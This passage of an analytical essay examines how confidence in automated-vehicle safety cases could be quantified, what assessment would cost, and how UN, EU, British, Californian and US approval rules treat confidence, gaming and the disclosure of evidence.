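To count the claims in a tree with h layers and branching factor n, Diemert and Weber use n^h − 1 without dividing by n − 1. That is correct when n is 2, but not for their own value of 1.72. With ten layers, the tree has about 313 claims, not 226. The mistake is most obvious for a tree with a single layer, where their formula gives 0.72 claims instead of one.

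Correcting the count adds about an hour to each total, because decisions about claims take little of the time. Diemert and Weber chose n so that the tree would match the published cases, which average 222 claims and answered doubts, and 131 pieces of evidence and residual doubts. If n is chosen again with the correct formula, about 1.64 subclaims per claim and 1.5 pieces of evidence per bottom claim fit those averages, and the totals return to 13, 14 and 26 hours.

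The error would matter more for an argument with a different shape. With five layers and three subclaims per claim, the published formula would give 242 claims, twice the true number.

For a case as large as Aurora's, with 500 claims, the model gives about 30 hours for Certus or the BBN method and just under 60 for the Dempster-Shafer method, assuming evidence in the same proportion to claims as in the published cases. That is little compared with the work of building and testing a driverless truck, so if five minutes per rating were realistic, effort would be a weak reason not to try these methods.

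### Several assessors and frequent releases

The estimates cover one person going through a finished argument once. They leave out learning the method, looking for and answering defeaters, and checking whether the default settings suit each step.

These figures also leave out the time assessors spend reaching agreement. Suppose three assessors apply Certus separately, taking 13 hours each, or 39 hours in total. If they disagree about a third of the 132 pieces of evidence and all three discuss each disagreement for 15 minutes, the discussions last 11 hours and add 33 hours of working time, bringing the total to 72 hours. (The rate of disagreement and the 15 minutes are invented.) Using a single assessor would save this time but would not address the practitioners' concern about subjectivity.

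Each software release adds work. Diemert's ventilator study combines a real safety argument with an invented history of use. In that history, a hundred ventilators, each running half the time, accumulate 162,000 hours in 135 days. Two of them run out of memory, which puts the error rate above the threshold for "danger", and belief in the top claim falls too low for continued use. The engineers correct the software but skip some of the more laborious tests. Certus can make a rating depend on whether current test results exist, so belief in the new version stays below the level required for release until the engineers run those tests.

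Certus recalculates the result automatically, but people still have to judge the new evidence. In the ventilator study, 22 of the 31 ratings of evidence were conditional expressions rather than fixed levels. If the same share of the 132 pieces of evidence in the model needed another five-minute review after each release, the reviews would take about 8 hours per release, or 94 hours a year with monthly releases, not counting the time to repeat the tests. A developer could avoid this work by keeping the old ratings, but would then be assuming that the update had made nothing worse.

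## What approval authorities ask of a safety case

Developers are more likely to quantify confidence in a safety case if an approval authority asks for the result. By December 2026, several authorities required a safety case or were about to. Their published requirements cover how safe an automated vehicle must be, but barely address how confident anyone must be that it meets that standard.

### The rules in late 2026

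UN Regulation No. 185 will probably apply in the most countries. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the text in June 2026, and on 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027. A parallel global technical regulation is open to countries outside that agreement, such as the United States, but Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that each country must implement it through its own rules.

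*UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) reports that both texts centre on a safety case. Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system and must show that their simulators and other test environments are credible (UN News, 2026). The ADS must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", a standard stated without a crash rate. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the forum that the texts rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service. The session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) do not mention a required degree of confidence.

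| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Safety case | Who judges it | Numerical risk target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Objection period ends in January 2027 | Yes | National approval authority | None |
| Britain | Act passed in 2024, safety principles still in draft | Yes, through the UN regulation | Approval authority, then the Secretary of State for Transport | None, by choice |
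| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Equivalent documentation | National approval authority | Indicative figure in the 2022 text |
| California | Adopted in April 2026 | A description of one | Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | None in the application requirements |
| US federal rules | No approval before sale | Under discussion | Nobody before sale | None |

The European Union's regulation (EUR-Lex consolidated version of 24 March 2026) requires documentation showing that the ADS is "free of unreasonable safety risks". Unusually, the original 2022 text includes an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for what could be acceptable when an ADS enters the market. It also allows manufacturers to justify a different measure.

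The target fatality rate has no confidence level, so it does not determine how much evidence is enough. By the classical method that RAND used, showing with 95% confidence that vehicles meet the target takes about 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 34 years for 100 vehicles running day and night. At 50% confidence, it takes about 7 million hours, or 8 years for the same fleet. Two authorities could therefore apply the same target and one could require more than four times as much driving as the other.

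China plans to apply a mandatory national standard from July 2027. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the standard builds on the draft global text, with "additional and more detailed provisions". A manufacturer may be able to reuse much of a safety case written for the UN regulation. But China does not belong to the 1958 agreement, so a UN approval has no automatic effect there.

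In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. *An Overview of the NHTSA Office of Automation Safety Activities* (Balk, 2026) lists the federal tasks as safety standards, exemptions, defects and research. In January 2026, NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft global regulation and on how it might relate to future domestic action (NHTSA, 2026). An NHTSA document of 9 October includes "Safety Case" among its potential chapters (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). NHTSA can order a recall when a defect appears, as it could have done with Waymo's school bus failures, but it does not examine the safety argument beforehand.

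### What California's minimum mileage can show

California's DMV finalised new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. The rules allow driverless heavy trucks and leave the state utilities commission's separate requirements for robotaxis unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). An applicant for a deployment permit must submit "a comprehensive description of a safety case" and describe the evidence in five areas: functional safety, safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires a yes-or-no statement, like the closing of a claim at Aurora: the manufacturer must certify that it "is satisfied", based on its tests, that the vehicles are safe.

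The numerical requirements in the rules are for test driving. Most manufacturers must complete 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads throughout the intended ODD. Low-speed vehicles need 10,000 miles, and heavy trucks need 500,000 with a test driver and another 500,000 without one.

Such distances can reveal frequent problems. If a certain kind of failure never occurs in 50,000 miles, the DMV can be 95% confident, in the classical sense, that it happens less than once in about 17,000 miles. Deaths are far too rare to assess this way. An ADS a hundred times as deadly as human drivers would still have about a 95% chance of completing 50,000 miles without killing anyone, and about a one in three chance of completing a million. Both figures ignore the deaths that a test driver would prevent. Under CBI, if an assessor began with 90% confidence that an ADS is a hundred times safer than human drivers,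 50,000 miles without a death would bring confidence that it is at least as safe as they are to only 90.005%. The mileage requirement makes sense as a check that the manufacturer has gained some experience in the ODD, but the safety case has to support everything else.

The California DMV also stopped collecting disengagement reports because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Zhao and colleagues had reached a similar view of disengagement rates. Manufacturers now report failures that prevent the ADS from driving reliably. This measure is closer to a safety claim, though someone still has to decide which events count.

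### Why Britain chose behaviour over a number

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a Statement of Safety Principles, intended to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make British roads safer overall. The Department for Transport published a draft on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, and ministers plan to lay the final version before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

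The draft has ten principles, such as obeying traffic law, responding to hazards proactively and interacting safely with the emergency services. None sets a numerical target. Some people had suggested one, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department gives three main reasons for declining. For some time, British trials will be too small to yield "statistically significant conclusions". A fair benchmark is hard to find, because risk varies between types of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. And collision figures become available only after a vehicle has been authorised, too late to inform that decision.

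The first and third reasons are sound when applied to a risk target, as RAND's 275 million miles illustrate, but they do not count against stating confidence. An assessor can be 80% or 99% confident that a vehicle obeys police officers without knowing its crash rate, and knowing which is more useful because crash data are scarce before launch.

The department assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, automated vehicles as a whole will be as safe as such drivers. Under Assurance 2.0, this step would need its own sideclaim, because an ADS can pass every behavioural test and still make mistakes that no person would make. The evidence offered for better outcomes comes mainly from Waymo and includes an 85% reduction in serious injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. The department concedes that this is a comparison with average drivers, by one operator, in another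 country. Waymo's benchmark would not meet the draft's tenth principle, which says that a manufacturer comparing its vehicle with human drivers should use data representative of British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules".

Assessors also need a practical meaning for "careful and competent". Britain's driving test agency and its Vehicle Certification Agency have adapted the framework for human driving tests to automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering holding automated lane keeping to the standard of a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. A proposal for the guidance document that accompanies the UN regulation would let manufacturers explain how they apply the concept, without presuming that any one approach is better (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). This flexibility suits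 vehicles as different as a shuttle and a truck, but it means two approved vehicles may have met different standards.

### A driverless taxi from application to annual report

Suppose a developer wants to run driverless taxis in a British city. The Act, the draft principles and the UN regulation already show the main stages of authorisation, though the government has yet to consult on the details.

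The developer first applies for type approval, which covers the vehicle's design, and submits a safety case containing claims, arguments and evidence. The approval authority audits the safety management system, examines how far it can trust the simulations and track tests, and assesses whether the case shows that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk.

No assessor can check every item in a case with hundreds of claims. A confidence figure for each claim could help assessors decide where to look, but confidence alone is a poor guide. The next table lists three invented claims and the number of injuries the planned fleet would cause per year if each claim were false.

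| Claim | Developer's confidence | Injuries a year if false | Doubt × injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taxi follows a police officer's hand signals | 80% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| It gives way to pedestrians at unlit crossings | 95% | 4 | 0.20 |
| It stops safely if the main brakes fail | 99% | 3 | 0.03 |

An assessor who started with the claim given the lowest confidence would examine the hand signals first, but doubt about the crossings accounts for five times as much expected harm. The ranking by expected harm also depends on the developer's honesty and judgement. If doubt about the brakes should be 10% instead of 1%, the claim about them moves from last place to first. The assessor should therefore also examine some of the claims given very high confidence, particularly those with severe consequences.

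After type approval comes authorisation. The Secretary of State decides whether the taxi can travel "safely and legally" by itself, with particular regard to the safety principles. An authorisation can carry conditions, and here confidence could help to determine how large the first deployment should be. Suppose the taxi would cause 50 deaths per billion miles if its safety case were wrong. With a doubt of 5%, the expected number of deaths from that possibility in 10 million miles is

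0.05 × 50 × 0.01 = 0.025

With a doubt of 20%, the same 0.025 is reached after 2.5 million miles. Because quadrupling the doubt cuts the mileage to a quarter, even a rough estimate of doubt is useful for setting a cap. Confidence bootstrapping could then justify raising the cap as the taxis drive without a mishap. The California DMV can already limit fleet size, location, speed and the weather in which vehicles operate, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, but the application requirements don't connect the size of a restriction to the size of a doubt.

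Once the taxis are in service, the developer reports on their performance. The Act lets regulators demand data and impose sanctions, and the Secretary of State must publish an assessment of the whole automated fleet every year. Because a year is a long time to wait if a claim becomes doubtful, the authority and the developer could agree in advance to start a review when confidence in an important claim falls below a certain level.

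Suppose confidence in the claim about crossings is 97% at authorisation and the review level is 90%. By Bayes' theorem, any observation at least 3.6 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true would trigger a review. Two independent observations, each twice as likely if the claim is false, would together lower confidence to 89%, even if neither violated an SPI. Separate thresholds cannot combine weak warnings in this way, but combining them requires someone to estimate how likely each observation would be if the claim were false.

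The California DMV's trigger for urgent action has no numerical threshold. The January 2026 draft of its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines an "imminent hazard" as a condition with "a substantial likelihood" that a severe injury may occur unless the DMV restricts operations. One official might take "a substantial likelihood" to mean 5% and another 50%. The vagueness leaves room for judgement in an emergency, but gives a manufacturer little idea of when to expect a ban.

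### Should authorities require a confidence figure?

Authorities could not yet use confidence figures to compare applications fairly, though such comparison is one argument for requiring them. One proposal for the UN guidance, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, is that assessors should judge each safety case "on its own merits". If developers also chose their own methods of calculation, two figures of 95% might not be comparable. An authority could prescribe a single method, but Graydon and Holloway examined twelve and found no strong evidence that any was trustworthy enough. Comparing successive versions of one vehicle is more promising, since the developer can keep the method and most of the judgements fixed.

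A better argument for requiring a number is that the developer would have to admit doubt. A manufacturer that "is satisfied" with its tests may be barely satisfied or almost certain, and neither California's certification nor the UN regulation's general standard distinguishes the two. If the developer had to state its confidence in each important claim, an assessor would learn that it was 80% confident in one of them and could ask why. An authority could get some of this information in words by requiring a list of the weakest claims, the doubts that remain and the findings that would make the developer withdraw the vehicle. Eliminative argumentation already produces much of that list and wouldn't require anyone to defend a percentage, but it wouldn't supply the numbers needed to set a mileage cap or combine weak warnings.

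The most serious objection to requiring a minimum confidence level is that developers would adjust their safety cases to reach it. If approval required 95% confidence, a developer could get there by splitting its strongest claims, choosing a generous rule or searching less thoroughly for defeaters. It would also have legal reasons to understate its doubts, because after a crash the victim's lawyers would quote any document in which the developer admitted to 20% doubt.

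An authority could reduce this temptation by having no pass mark and by scoring the figures later. For instance, it could charge each claim the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Suppose a developer really is 80% confident. If it reports 80%, its expected penalty is

0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16

If it reports 95%, the expected penalty rises to 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.9025 = 0.1825. Honest reporting gives the best expected score, but the difference is small, and a company that gains months of revenue by launching earlier might accept the higher penalty. Scoring also works only for claims that operation can confirm or refute within a few years. It would be more useful for identifying habitually overconfident developers than for punishing a single exaggeration.

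False precision is easier to deal with, because an authority only needs to know whether confidence meets the threshold for its decision. It can ask for a range and for the assumptions that would move the result across that threshold. If the threshold falls inside the range, the decision depends on judgement, which a single figure would not have shown.

Assessors may struggle to check the calculations. Approval authorities have long experience with brakes and lights, but less with prior distributions or dependent neural networks. The DMV may consult outside experts, but the rules don't require it to, and its $3,275 application fee would pay for only a few days of their time. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes the UN's guidance document, which is meant to help authorities interpret the requirements and the evidence consistently. The drafters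 expected to submit a revised version in September 2026.

An assessor can expose many weak figures without repeating the calculation, by asking the developer:

- What exactly is the claim, and does the figure express confidence in it or a success rate in tests?
- What was the confidence before the main test, and what would it have been if the test had failed?
- Which pieces of evidence share a dataset, a simulator or a specification?
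- Does the result change if someone splits a claim in two or merges two claims?
- How low does the figure go if the least certain assumption is false?

A developer that cannot answer the second question has probably chosen its figure after seeing the result. Most of the averaging methods that Graydon and Holloway criticised would fail the fourth question. An authority whose staff cannot follow the answers should not require the figures, because it would be endorsing numbers that nobody had checked.

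The case for requiring an overall confidence figure with a pass mark is currently weak. The case is stronger for asking applicants to state their confidence in a few important claims and give the reasoning behind each figure. The assessor would still make the decision, and an authority that collected these figures from every applicant could eventually learn whether they are informative.

### Who gets to see the evidence

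In October 2021 someone used California's public records law to ask the DMV for Waymo's deployment permit application. According to O'Hagan Meyer's *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information*, Waymo had marked parts of the application as confidential, including answers to the DMV's follow-up questions. The company sued to prevent their release. The Next Web (2022) reported that a Sacramento court ruled in February 2022 that Waymo could keep the disputed safety information secret. A year later, after 18 requests for records, a draft of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution L-619* (2023) proposed releasing the permit applications the commission held, with some portions withheld.

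Waymo had an understandable interest in secrecy, since an application may describe how the vehicle handles difficult situations and when it requests help from remote staff, which competitors would like to know. The public has an interest in disclosure, because people who never agreed to take part in a deployment share the road with its vehicles.

In its statement of reasons for California's new rules, the DMV explains that manufacturers should describe how their evidence supports the safety case but need not submit all of it, because it may be "highly technical and voluminous". The DMV can ask for more. If it does not, any test results not submitted stay with the manufacturer. The DMV must then assess the safety case without seeing them, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request because the agency never received them.

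A confidence figure is of little use to anyone in that position. Suppose a developer says it is 97% confident that its taxis fail to give way to emergency vehicles in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. If it also discloses 3,500 such encounters without a failure, anyone can confirm the figure with a Bayesian calculation that uses a uniform prior. If it discloses only 500 encounters without a failure, the same calculation gives 39%. The rest of the confidence must then come from other evidence or from the developer's opinion, and the public can ask which. If the developer doesn't disclose the number of encounters, nobody outside the company can tell which case applies.

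For each important claim, a developer could publish the number of relevant encounters and failures, the software versions involved and its confidence in the claim beforehand. This would reveal little about how the ADS works, and the developer could keep its designs and source code private. An independent auditor could check the counts against the full logs. In Britain, the annual report on the automated fleet would be a natural place to publish them. Respondents to the government's earlier call for evidence commented extensively on collecting, auditing and publishing data, but the department has not yet decided what manufacturers will have to disclose.
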